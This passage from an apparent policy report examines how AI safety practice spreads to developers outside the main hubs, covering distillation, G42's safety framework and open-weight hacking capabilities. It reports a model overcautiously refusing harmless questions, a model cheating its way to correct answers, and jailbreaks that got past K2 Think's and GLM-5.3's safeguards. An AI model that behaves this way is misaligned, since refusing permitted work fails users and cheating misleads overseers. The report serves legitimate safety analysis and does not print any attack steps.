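A developer can also copy behaviour without copying weights. In distillation, the developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. What the new model learns depends heavily on the questions. A million solved maths problems will teach it a lot of maths but give it hardly any examples of refusing. If the developer includes dangerous requests and the stronger model refuses them, the new model can learn to refuse as well.

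MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, used distillation for its K2-V2 model of December 2025. According to the technical report, *K2-V2* (2025), OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B wrote most of the answers in the second stage of training. The developers had to delete phrases such as "Now to answer as ChatGPT" that kept appearing in the data. They also added a set of harmful questions and jailbreak attempts, built from four public collections, so the safety training didn't depend on what the other questions covered.

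Models can also pass along less visible traits. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which one model picked up another's preferences from unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. The effect appeared when both models had started from the same base. This gives some reason to worry about bad behaviour spreading between related models, and little reason to expect good behaviour to spread by itself between unrelated ones.

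Distillation leaves out most of what a safety framework contains. A developer that trains on OpenAI's answers may get a model that refuses requests as OpenAI's models do, but it doesn't get the capability thresholds, the tests or the people who decide whether to release a model.

### From K2 Think to K2 Think V2

The K2 models from Abu Dhabi show what happens when a developer first builds on foreign weights and then replaces them with its own. On 9 September 2025, MBZUAI and G42 (2025) launched K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model that did very well on maths competitions. The announcement called it "fully open source" and a defining moment for AI in the UAE, but mentioned neither safety tests nor Alibaba's Qwen. The technical report, *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025), mentioned both and explained that the model was built from Qwen2.5-32B.

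The developers started from the base version of Alibaba's model, so they did not get the refusals that Alibaba trained into the chat version. They trained it first on answers distilled from other models, covering maths, code, science, instruction following and general chat, and then on about 92,000 problems with checkable answers. The report doesn't describe any dataset made for safety. Any refusals must have come mostly from traces in the base model and the distilled answers, or from written instructions given to the model when it ran.

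Cheng and colleagues tested the result on public safety benchmarks, where higher scores mean safer behavior, using 100 cases from each. They published the scores, including the bad ones.

| Area | Average score | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.83 | Physical safety, 0.49 |
| Staying safe in long conversations | 0.89 | A test of difficult dialogues, 0.73 |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | 0.56 | Keeping its instructions private, 0.35 |
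| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.72 | Hidden harmful instructions, 0.37 |
| Overall | 0.75 | |

K2 Think also scored only 0.47 on refusing to help with cyberattacks.

Soon after K2 Think's launch, the security company Adversa got past its safeguards. According to SecurityWeek's *UAE’s K2 Think AI Jailbroken Through Its Own Transparency Features*, the unusually full reasoning that K2 Think showed users revealed too much about its safety rules, and Adversa exploited this. Adversa's example was a request for instructions to hotwire a car. The developers' own score of 0.35 for keeping instructions private had already pointed to this kind of weakness.

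Adversa didn't suggest that the attack would work on other chatbots, because most of them show less of their reasoning. But hiding the reasoning protects a model only on the developer's website, because anyone running downloaded weights can see everything the model writes and change its instructions.

For the next version, MBZUAI trained its own base. K2-V2 has 70 billion parameters, and the university opened its data composition, training code and intermediate versions to inspection, according to MBZUAI's *K2* (2025). In the developers' safety tests, it gave the desired response in 12,702 of 14,700 cases:

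12,702 ÷ 14,700 ≈ 86.4%

This can't be compared directly with K2 Think's 0.75 because the sets of tests differ. But the developers also ran both models on the same 58 datasets, and K2-V2 did better in every category. Its main new fault was excessive caution. It scored 0.11 on one set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python program. Many of its other low scores were for jailbreaks.

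K2 Think V2, built on K2-V2, followed in January 2026. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) reports safety rates above 97 per cent in three areas and 83 per cent in a fourth, "Data & Infrastructure". That area covers privacy and physical safety, and the developers rate it as a critical risk. The model refused 89.5 per cent of requests to write code that exploits software flaws. The developers also say they fixed the excessive caution. The summary table has no line for jailbreaks, which had been an embarrassing problem for the old model, so the two models are hard to compare on this point.

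K2-V2's refusals seem to have survived further training on maths, code and science. This is an encouraging exception to the studies of harmless training, though the training method was different. K2 Think V2 learned by trial and reward from its own attempts, while most of those studies trained models to imitate example answers. MBZUAI also tested the finished model before release, so it could have noticed if the refusals had weakened.

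On this evidence, Abu Dhabi's developers lost no useful safeguards by moving from Qwen to their own base model, because K2 Think had inherited hardly any. Safety improved when they added safety data, which they could also have added to Qwen. Having their own base gave them control over every stage and let outsiders see more of what they had done.

MBZUAI describes K2 Think V2 as "100% sovereign", but an American model generated most of the answers used to train its conversational behaviour. It is not clear that South Korea's rule about weights would have covered this use of another model's output.

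The published scores measure how well the K2 models refuse and resist manipulation, not how much they could help with a dangerous task if further training removed their refusals. G42's framework calls for tests of dangerous abilities. G42 helped launch K2 Think, but MBZUAI developed it, and the launch announcement and published scores don't show whether G42 applied its framework.

K2 Think V2 is also unlikely to pass its better safeguards on to many derivatives. Its Hugging Face page showed 1,008 downloads in a month, compared with 153.6 million for Qwen models in February 2026.

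### Safeguards in smaller languages

Even if the Bengaluru start-up's training leaves the refusals intact in English, they may be weaker in less widely used languages. Developers write most refusal examples in widely used languages, and what a model learns from them carries over only partly to others. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training data as in major ones. The gap has probably narrowed since then, but the joint tests that Singapore led in 2025 still found safeguards somewhat weaker outside English.

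Derivatives do not generally close this gap. Local developers make many of them for local users, but Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives tend to drop languages and move towards English alone. A developer that adds Kannada is unusual, and may not find a ready-made safety test for the resulting model.

Some local developers are building their own safety tests. In June 2026 the South Korean telecoms company KT published one, KSAFE-MM, with Korea University. Kim (2026), in *KT Unveils AI Safety Benchmark Reflecting Korean Culture*, reports that it has 14,135 examples combining text and images. One part adapts global risks to Korean settings. Another covers local issues, including the dispute with Japan over the Dokdo islets and fraud in *jeonse*, a lease for which the tenant pays a very large deposit. The researchers tested 12 models with it, including Google's Gemma and Naver's HyperCLOVA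 X.

A translated American test would miss a chatbot that helps a landlord cheat a tenant out of a *jeonse* deposit. KT's method could also help much smaller countries. Software collects sensitive topics from local online communities, writes the questions, makes the images and adds jailbreak attempts, which saves most of the cost of expert reviewers. KT has tried the same process in Japanese and has also released a broader multilingual test called XL-SafetyBench.

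Topics collected automatically from online communities reflect what people there argue about. People rarely post about whether a chatbot could help with a nerve agent, so a test built this way may be a poor measure of the most severe risks. The local questions can also be hard to reuse elsewhere, because an answer about Dokdo that seems safe in South Korea may look biased in Japan.

### Apertus and the value of a record

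Switzerland's Apertus is a more fully open model than Qwen. Two technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) credits the Swiss group with publishing the model's weights, data and training code. Mozilla also checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the official definition of open-source AI requires.

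Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025.

Apertus's Swiss developers documented choices that most companies don't disclose. They trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, removed personal data, and excluded websites whose owners had opted out, even if the opt-out came after the text was collected. A developer that builds on Apertus inherits this record. Further training can make the model's refusal scores out of date in an afternoon, but the record of its original training data stays accurate.

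Anyone can retrain Apertus, as they can Qwen, and the record does not prevent this. The choices above are mainly about copyright, privacy and language. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, also falls below the EU's compute threshold.

Still, a developer that controls pre-training can leave detailed material about pathogens or weapons out of the training text, which developers building on Qwen cannot do. Somebody who later weakened the model's refusals would then get less dangerous information from it, and would have to teach it the missing knowledge. The developer could also publish the filter so that others could check it. This is a better safety argument for home-grown models than the one about foreign control, but governments that fund such models have rarely made it.

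### Whether open weights spread safety work too

Supporters argue that open weights spread safety research and tools along with the risks. People in Seoul or Abu Dhabi can study a model closely without asking a company in San Francisco for permission. Hugging Face (2026) adds that governments can adapt open models to local data under their own laws.

The research half of this argument is well supported. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that 44 per cent of the 2026 papers that used a single family of language models used an open one, and 87 per cent of those that used several included at least one open family. These figures cover all research with language models, so they don't show how much of it was about safety. Without access to the weights, though, researchers couldn't have used a probe to examine what happens to refusals.

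Researchers also concentrate on the models that developers build on. Among papers that studied a single model family, Qwen accounted for half of the open-model choices. This makes the findings more useful to the many developers who use Qwen, but leaves smaller families less examined.

The evidence on tools is more mixed. MBZUAI clearly benefited from shared work, since it built its safety data from public collections and ran its tests with a public evaluation program. Developers can also download safety classifiers, such as the two open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard models that OpenAI released in October 2025, which judge content against a policy the developer writes.

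Mistral followed in August 2026 with Shieldstral, so this sort of tool now also comes from outside the hubs. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026), a developer gives it an instruction, the content to check, and a question, such as whether an advertisement contains unsafe material. Shieldstral answers yes or no and gives a score. Mistral trained it on closely matched pairs, such as one text that teaches the reader to deploy ransomware and another that helps a defender detect it. Mistral reports averages of 84.9 per cent on text safety benchmarks and 83.8 per cent on images. With 3 billion parameters, it fits on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, which even a small start-up can afford.

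A classifier has one clear advantage over trained-in refusals, since retraining the main model does not change the classifier. If the start-up's Kannada training left its model answering 40 out of 100 dangerous requests, a classifier that caught 80 per cent of those answers would stop 32 and let 8 through. These numbers are invented, and a real classifier might do worse in Kannada. Mistral describes better multilingual coverage as future work.

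The start-up has to choose to run the classifier, though, and can run it only on its own service. If it also publishes its weights, as Sarvam and the Korean teams do, a person who downloads them to plan a cyberattack will leave the classifier off. Classifiers like Shieldstral can therefore do a lot for a careful developer's customers but almost nothing to stop deliberate misuse of weights that are already public.

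## Whether advisers and people who change employers carry safety practice

A developer that downloads open weights doesn't get anyone who knows how to run an uplift trial or when to hold back a release. It can get that knowledge by consulting outside specialists or by hiring people who have done the work elsewhere. If safety norms spread through professional ties, developers should be doing at least one of these. The evidence about advisers is decent but comes from one company, G42, and there is much less evidence about hiring.

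### What G42 borrowed and what it changed

G42 signed the Seoul pledge in May 2024 and published its safety framework on 6 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. The company had help from METR, which is based in Berkeley, and from SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. G42 (2025) credited both in its press release.

METR advised on the text of G42's framework, so its finding that the framework has all nine elements isn't independent, which makes G42's good marks less convincing. SaferAI's involvement was already a reason to be careful with the study that ranked G42 third.

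In March 2025 METR printed excerpts from twelve frameworks side by side, so anyone can compare G42's rules with those of other companies.

| Subject | A comparable rule | G42's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | OpenAI: the model helps someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a threat, or helps an expert to develop a new one | The model helps someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon, or helps to design new and much more damaging ones |
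| Cyberattacks | Magic, an American start-up: the model cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold | The model automates powerful attacks that could cause "critical damage" |
| Weights not secure enough | Anthropic: pause training of models that are as capable or more so | Pause further development of the model's capabilities |
| Safeguards too weak for release | Anthropic: use stopgap measures or, if those fail, withdraw the model | Restrict the model's deployment |
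| Models that trail the leaders | Anthropic: compare a new model with the last one that Anthropic fully tested | Compare it with another company's model |

The biological threshold is close to OpenAI's, including its reference to introductory biology. The halt condition follows Anthropic's logic, in which training stops if security is weak and release stops if safeguards are weak. It is firmer than Google DeepMind's, under which the response to a worrying model "may involve" a pause. With good advisers, a company in Abu Dhabi could evidently write a policy as strong as those of some leading developers, or stronger.

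G42 left out some of what it could have copied. Its thresholds cover biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones, yet its second level of safeguards should stop a determined user from getting advice on any of the four. A model that could help with a nerve agent but not with a pathogen or a cyberattack would cross no threshold, so the framework would not trigger those safeguards.

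The cyberattack threshold has no number, so G42 would have to decide what counts as critical damage after seeing the test results. The top two of G42's four security levels for model weights are also hard to tell apart, because both require G42 to withstand concerted, state-supported attempts at theft.

G42's most useful adaptation is its rule for models that trail the leaders. G42 first runs benchmarks that are related to a particular danger and take little effort. If its model scores lower than an outside model that is definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own is below it too and skips the in-depth tests. This lets a developer that is behind rely on testing another company has already done.

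The rule works only while there is a suitable model to compare with. In the same month G42 published, OpenAI reported that its deep research system, without safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. A G42 model that matched it could hardly be presumed safe on that basis. The rule should therefore require G42 to run more of its own tests as it gets closer to the frontier.

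G42 also wrote that it "may" test models made for Arabic or Hindi in those languages. This would address a gap in English-only testing, but G42 did not commit to doing so. It recognised a need for safeguards on biological design tools (AI models for designing biological molecules and systems) but left most of the details for later.

Naver's framework suggests that a company can also adopt much of other developers' safety practice by reading what they publish. Naver aims to test its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has risen sixfold, and uses computing power as one indicator of performance. Anthropic's rule uses a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements, and OpenAI's uses a twofold increase. Naver chose a shorter interval than Anthropic but allowed more growth between tests. Naver may also have had advisers, so we can't tell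 what METR and SaferAI added by comparing Naver with G42.

### Whether the advisers caused G42 to act

G42 had strong reasons to want a respectable framework, regardless of who helped write it. It had promised one at Seoul and wanted American chips. Microsoft owns a minority stake in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sits on G42's board, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*. Microsoft had also signed the Seoul pledge, and METR found all nine elements in its framework.

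The advisers therefore probably shaped the wording more than the decision to publish. The wording still matters, because a company that only wants to look responsible could easily publish vague principles. But an adviser can help only a company that asks. Mistral still has no framework, although it is based in the same country as SaferAI.

### Which of its promises G42 has kept

G42 made several promises that outsiders can check, at least in part. Its progress by late 2026 was mixed.

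| What G42 announced in February 2025 | What followed | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| A Frontier AI Governance Board | It began with four named members. By October 2025 a committee with a wider remit had taken over its role | Yes, in a changed form |
| Internal governance audits | G42 has described how auditing fits into its procedures but not what any audit found | Unclear |
| An outside review every year | It was still a plan in October 2025, and G42 doesn't seem to have published one since | No public sign of it |
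| A transparency report | G42 published one in October 2025, and no second edition seems to have followed | Once |
| Sharing information about threats with industry partners | G42 joined a security alliance started by Nvidia in July 2026 | Possibly |

The yearly review matters most, because it would bring outsiders back after the advisers had left. G42's framework describes it as a check on whether the rules are adequate by industry standards, while the press release describes it as a check on whether G42 complies with them. A reviewer could find the rules excellent without checking whether anyone follows them. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), eight months after the launch, still described outside audits in the future tense. Counting from the launch, the first was due by February 2026.

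According to its transparency report, G42 set up a repository to track every model from the design phase, and 92 per cent of its full-time employees had completed basic training on AI risks and ethics. Projects can't go ahead if a review committee finds the risk too high and the team can't reduce it. But the report has no results from tests for biological or cyberattack capabilities, so readers can't tell how close any G42 model is to a threshold.

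The lack of results is odd because, along with its framework, G42 had launched the X-Risks Leaderboard to score models on dangers in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The transparency report instead features two other leaderboards, one for medical models and one for Arabic, which don't measure those dangers.

G42 has also overstated which risks its thresholds cover. The press release and the transparency report include autonomous decision-making, but the framework's initial list has only biological threats and cyberattacks, and G42's website describes autonomy as a potential future addition.

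The original board had a conflict of interest too. Andrew Jackson, who led it as G42's chief responsible AI officer, was also chief executive of Inception, a G42 company that develops AI products. The later committee may have removed this conflict, but the report lists the committee's duties and not its members.

*UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, called frontier open models "essential" when the company joined the alliance. G42's website mentions open-source release only at the lowest of its framework's four security levels, for models with no significant security risks. If G42 builds a more dangerous model and wants to publish the weights, it will have to choose between following the framework and acting on its support for open models. That choice would test the framework much better than anything that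 has happened so far.

### METR's templates for other developers

METR can't spend months with every developer, but anyone can copy its example frameworks. The main idea of its framework for developers behind the frontier, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, is to spend little on testing until a cheap test gives a reason to spend more.

1. The developer gives its best models inexpensive general tests, such as question answering, maths and programming. It sets a limit for each test, somewhat below what the leading models scored in early 2024.
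2. It also runs inexpensive tests related to particular dangers. One asks about laboratory protocols. Human experts score 79 per cent on it, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 57 per cent.
3. It checks that the model has had no special training on chemical or biological data.
4. If the model stays below every limit and passes the data check, the developer can carry on. If it fails on even one point, the full hazard tests begin.
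5. A full test for weapons risk can include an uplift trial that uses harmless tasks needing similar skills. The testers also work hard to draw out the model's abilities, for example by training it not to refuse.
6. An internal committee and an outside organisation review the results. The developer can't train a stronger model than they have approved, and it stops frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks that its security is good enough.

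Suppose a start-up in Bengaluru sets its limits at 80 per cent for general knowledge and 50 per cent for laboratory protocols. Its new model scores 76 and 54. The model is unimpressive overall, but the second score is over the limit, so the start-up has to run the full tests. A rule based only on general ability or training compute would not have required them. These figures are invented because METR left the limits blank for each developer to fill in.

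The start-up would also have to forecast how much more compute it could use before crossing a limit, and discuss the forecast with an outside auditor every three to six months. That would give it time to find evaluators before it needs them. Once the full tests apply, it would have to repeat them at least every six months, and whenever a new model uses four times the effective compute of the last one tested. An outside organisation would check every year that the start-up is following its policy.

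This is a sensible answer to the complaint that safety costs too much for small developers. But it is out of date, because a good small open-weight model from 2026 can beat the leading models of early 2024 on many of these tests. A serious developer that used the template today would probably have to go straight to the full tests. METR itself warns that this part of the template may not be adequate for laboratories with the most advanced models.

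Raising the limits to match the leaders of 2026 would defeat their purpose, even though METR offered the date only as an example. The early limits made sense because models below them seemed unlikely to be dangerous, and nobody can say that of every model released since. A developer that raised the limits would need evidence that models at the new level are safe without special protection.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is for companies that have reached the frontier. It draws mainly on the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice and secondarily on existing company frameworks, so a developer that copied it would be following both. METR published an earlier version in English, French and Simplified Chinese, so Mistral could have started from a free draft in French. Developers in Seoul, Tokyo and Abu Dhabi would have had to translate it themselves.

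It is hard to find out who has used either of METR's templates. METR calls them illustrative and doesn't name any developer that has copied one. It has also given up its rights to the frontier draft, so users don't need to credit METR.

G42 is the developer most likely to have benefited from the templates. Its rule about weaker models resembles a passage in the pre-frontier template, which says a developer can sometimes rule out a dangerous ability by comparing its model with one that someone else has tested. But METR was advising G42 directly around the time METR wrote the template, so either could have got the idea from the other. There is little sign that the templates affected other developers, and they had not persuaded any of the late signatories by December 2025.

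### What the founders brought with them

Several developers outside the hubs have founders who used to work for the leading laboratories or their parent companies. If experience in a hub were enough to spread safety practice, these companies should have stronger safety practices than their peers.

| Developer | Founders and where they had worked | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch at Google DeepMind; Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix at Meta | None by June 2026 |
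| Cohere | Aidan Gomez and Nick Frosst at Google Brain, a research group later merged into Google DeepMind | Published by March 2025, without capability thresholds or halt conditions |
| Sakana AI | David Ha and Llion Jones at Google | Unknown |
| Sarvam | Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar at AI4Bharat, an Indian-language research group in Chennai | Unknown |

Advisers and people who change employers don't carry safety practice with them. Mistral's founders had excellent connections to the hubs, but the company came last in the Future of Life Institute's index. G42 has the most complete framework outside the hubs, which it developed by asking for advice.

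One explanation is that these founders had worked on making models better, and a person can spend years in a team doing that without running a dangerous-capability test. Lample and Lacroix helped build Meta's first Llama model, and Mensch worked on training large models efficiently. Gomez, Jones and six others wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

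All the founders in the table had left their old employers before Anthropic published the first safety framework, so they could not have brought the practice with them. Mistral's example therefore rules out only the version of the professional explanation in which time at a famous laboratory is enough to pass on safety practice. It gives little indication of what would happen if Mistral hired ten people who had spent 2025 testing models at Anthropic.

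Mistral's case suggests that friendships with former colleagues aren't enough to spread safety practice either. Google DeepMind and Meta both published safety frameworks after Mistral's founders, Mensch, Lample and Lacroix, had left, but Mistral did not follow.

### When the people responsible for safety leave

Staff who move can also take knowledge out of a company. Under Naver's framework, the Future AI Center brings teams together to discuss the risks of AI systems, a working group decides which issues to escalate, and the board makes the final decision. Ha Jung-woo headed the centre before joining the South Korean government. If people do carry safety norms between jobs, Ha is a likely example, because he moved from a company with a framework to a government that funds models.

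So far there is little public sign of this, either in the state contest or in Ha's reported comments on the American export controls. Ha may have argued for more in private, and the science ministry, rather than Ha, ran the contest. The case mainly shows that it is hard to judge people's influence from their career history.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, on safety research priorities, lists Sara Hooker, formerly Cohere's vice president of research, as working at Adaption Labs. Cohere's framework gives the chief scientist the final say on whether a product is safe enough to release, so the company's caution depends heavily on who holds that job. A written rule for when to halt would survive a change of staff better than one person's judgement.

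### Where newly trained safety researchers go

Training programmes could supply people who can do safety work but have never worked for a leading laboratory. The best known, MATS, brings new researchers to Berkeley or London to work with experienced ones. Smaller groups, including ILINA in Nairobi, Condor Camp in Brazil and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, have tried to build expertise elsewhere. In India, the network of universities behind the national AI Safety Institute could do something similar.

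These people do meet the developers. The Singapore document lists a G42 employee alongside people from MATS, the Singapore hub, AI Safety Asia and Korea's AI Safety Institute. DiMaggio and Powell would expect professional norms to spread through shared meetings. But the list doesn't show that anyone on it changed how their company tests models.

Some developers train people themselves. G42's transparency report describes QudraTech, a programme that teaches Emiratis red-teaming and data labelling. It had 130 people working on six projects, and 94 per cent of participants had no previous experience with AI. Most of the achievements G42 lists involve Arabic, such as speech recordings and digitised pages. People who know Gulf dialects could be very good at finding harmful requests that an English-speaking tester would miss. G42 could start building a useful safety team from these trainees.

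The Gulf also has safety researchers who don't depend on an American adviser. MBZUAI's *Highlighting LLM safety* describes a leaderboard from LibrAI, a start-up with roots at the university, that scores models on both ability and safety and penalises a gap between the two. A model with 90 for ability and 50 for safety would rank below one with 70 for each, although their averages are the same. This rewards developers for improving safety along with ability, but a very safe, weak model could also reduce its penalty by becoming more capable.

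### Whether the hubs attract the most safety-minded people

Professional ties could also draw safety-minded researchers away from developers outside the hubs. A researcher in Nairobi or Bengaluru who cares a great deal about severe risks will find that most jobs addressing them are in San Francisco and London. Programmes that bring people to those cities for training make the move easier. If the most worried people leave, those who remain at the local developer are less likely to ask for a test or object to a release.

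Programmes can easily overlook this loss if they measure success by how many trainees find work in AI safety. If a programme trained ten people in Nairobi and eight found such work, it could report a success rate of 80 per cent even if seven of the eight had moved to London, leaving Kenya with only one more safety researcher.

The leading companies' professional networks are also hard for latecomers to enter. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body where large developers work together on biological risks, cyberattacks, security and safety frameworks. According to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), members must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and have a track record on safety. Its listed board members come from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The membership requirements keep out companies that only want the prestige, but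 also the developers that have the most to learn.

People who move to a hub can still help developers elsewhere. METR's staff helped G42 from California, and a researcher from Bengaluru who works in London could advise Sarvam. Some will return home with skills they could not have learned there. The public evidence is too thin to support even a rough estimate of whether other places lose safety expertise to the hubs or eventually get it back.

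### What better evidence would look like

Ordinary statistics on the migration of AI researchers would not show whether people carry safety practice to new employers, because they typically record where people studied and where they work now, not what safety work they did. Mensch's move from Google DeepMind to Mistral would count as a transfer of talent from a hub laboratory, and so would the move of an engineer who had spent two years running uplift trials.

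A better study would start with the technical staff of the twelve main developers outside the hubs. For each person hired since September 2023, researchers would record whether an earlier job involved dangerous-capability tests, safeguards or release decisions. They would then check whether the developer began testing, or wrote a framework, soon after people with that experience arrived. Much of this information is on public career pages, and interviews could fill some of the gaps.

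Researchers would need to establish the order of events, because a company that has already decided to take safety seriously will hire safety staff. Cases where people arrive for unrelated reasons would be more informative. For example, if regulators approve Cohere's combination with Aleph Alpha, two groups of engineers will come together in one company for commercial reasons, and researchers could see whether either group's testing habits spread to the other.

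Researchers could study training programmes by comparing where narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected applicants work two years later. That would show whether a programme creates safety researchers or mostly selects people who would have entered the field anyway, and whether it makes them more likely to leave home. Programmes already have the applicant lists, but they would need the applicants' consent and would have to be willing to publish unflattering results.

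## Whether late adoption leaves a dangerous gap

Late adoption becomes a problem when a model gains a dangerous ability before its developer has the matching safeguard. A developer with nobody to run dangerous-capability tests may still do no harm if its models can't do anything dangerous.

### How to calculate the exposed period

Count from the day a leading laboratory's model first gains some dangerous ability. Another developer's model gains it g months later, and that developer has the matching safeguard in place s months after the same starting day. Then:

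exposed period = s − g months, or zero if s is smaller than g

The companies in this table are invented.

| Hypothetical case | Model gains the ability (g) | Safeguard is in place (s) | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, far behind the leaders | Month 20 | Month 14 | None |
| Company B, close behind but slow on safety | Month 5 | Month 23 | 18 months |
| Company A again, after its models start to catch up | Month 8 | Month 14 | 6 months |

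Company A has its safeguard ready in month 14 in both cases. It becomes exposed only because its models improve faster, and its safety staff could truthfully report that they were working as quickly as before.

A developer can adopt a practice well after the leaders and still have it in time, because the leaders sometimes introduce a practice long before they need it. Anthropic published its framework 31 months before it announced the hacking ability discussed below. Naver, G42 and Cohere published theirs within 18 months of Anthropic's, more than a year before that announcement. But a framework is only a plan for safeguards, and the developer still has to build them.

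The formula doesn't work for open weights. The developer can't recall the copies, so for them the exposed period never ends.

The formula also leaves out what attackers can get elsewhere. If they can already download an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a second one adds little danger, no matter how long its exposed period lasts.

### How far open-weight models trail the leaders

The best estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones are for hacking. People can use closed models only through a service that the developer controls. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind. The best ones released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

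To get these figures, the testers find an older closed model with about the same score and count the months between the release dates. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. The testers also put GLM-5.2 in a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of nearly seven months.

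A developer that always takes eight months to add a safeguard would have had no exposed period with a ten-month lag, but would have a four-month exposed period with a four-month lag.

AISI had only a few simulated networks, and none had active defenders. Its testers also made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, so the true gap may be smaller. Other errors make followers look stronger than they are. When the AI security company Irregular tested Z.ai's next model, it found that the model had cheated to get some correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

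An average lag in months can also hide a large difference on the most dangerous tasks. In July 2026, American and British government testers examined how well Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write exploits, which turn a software flaw into a break-in. According to NIST, the American standards agency, none of Kimi K3's 41 attempts achieved the most severe result, which lets an attacker take over the target. The most capable models achieved it in an average of 20 out of 41 attempts.

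General measures of ability are even more sensitive to the choice of test. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the tests in its main index, and the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one went from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, though Moonshot had promised its weights but not yet published them. The best models that people could download scored 32, against 58 for the leader. Most of the new index uses private questions or answers, which developers can't train their models on, and this may be why the followers did worse.

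Later estimates for hacking are close to AISI's. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index from the research group Epoch AI on which GLM-5.3 was the best open model. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the gap as broadly unchanged. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro five months after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, and the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one.

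All these open models come from Chinese companies inside the hubs. Developers elsewhere that train their own models are probably at least as far behind the leading models, since none of them has a model known to be better at hacking than these open ones.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. The company gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In the Anthropic post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

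Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of hacking tests and that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. The comparison doesn't show that Mythos Preview was ordinary, because AISI counted both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts on one and 3 of 10 on the other (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

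The restriction gave defenders a head start of about four months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with open weights in August, and Fasano and colleagues found that it too could build complete exploits by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. The same attacks never worked on the Claude models with safeguards.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison. US government testers separately judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, but that doesn't show it is equal to Mythos Preview. If Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 7 months is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matched the leading models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. If the lag is counted back from October, when Epoch AI published the estimate, GLM-5.3 matched the leading models of about March or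 April.

GLM-5.3 is dangerous even if it is slightly weaker. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that, in a controlled test, the model could produce a serious attack on widely used software with $1,000 of computing. GLM-5.3's exposed period began in August and has no end date.

### What Mistral has released

European banks got little benefit from the head start, because most had no access to Mythos. In May 2026, Mistral was discussing its own security model with them, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access*. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told the French National Assembly that letting Mythos scan the French military's source code would create an "irreparable dependency". He also called the discussion of Mythos "fear-mongering" and said that existing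 models, including Mistral's, could already find software flaws.

It isn't clear whether Mistral Large 4, released in October, is the product the banks discussed, but Mistral promotes it for the same kind of work. Two independent tests give very different impressions of its ability. The Cyber Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in September, measures how well a model finds and fixes software flaws. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* tests whether models can break into 100 practice web systems without seeing the source code.

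| Test | Mistral Large 4 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
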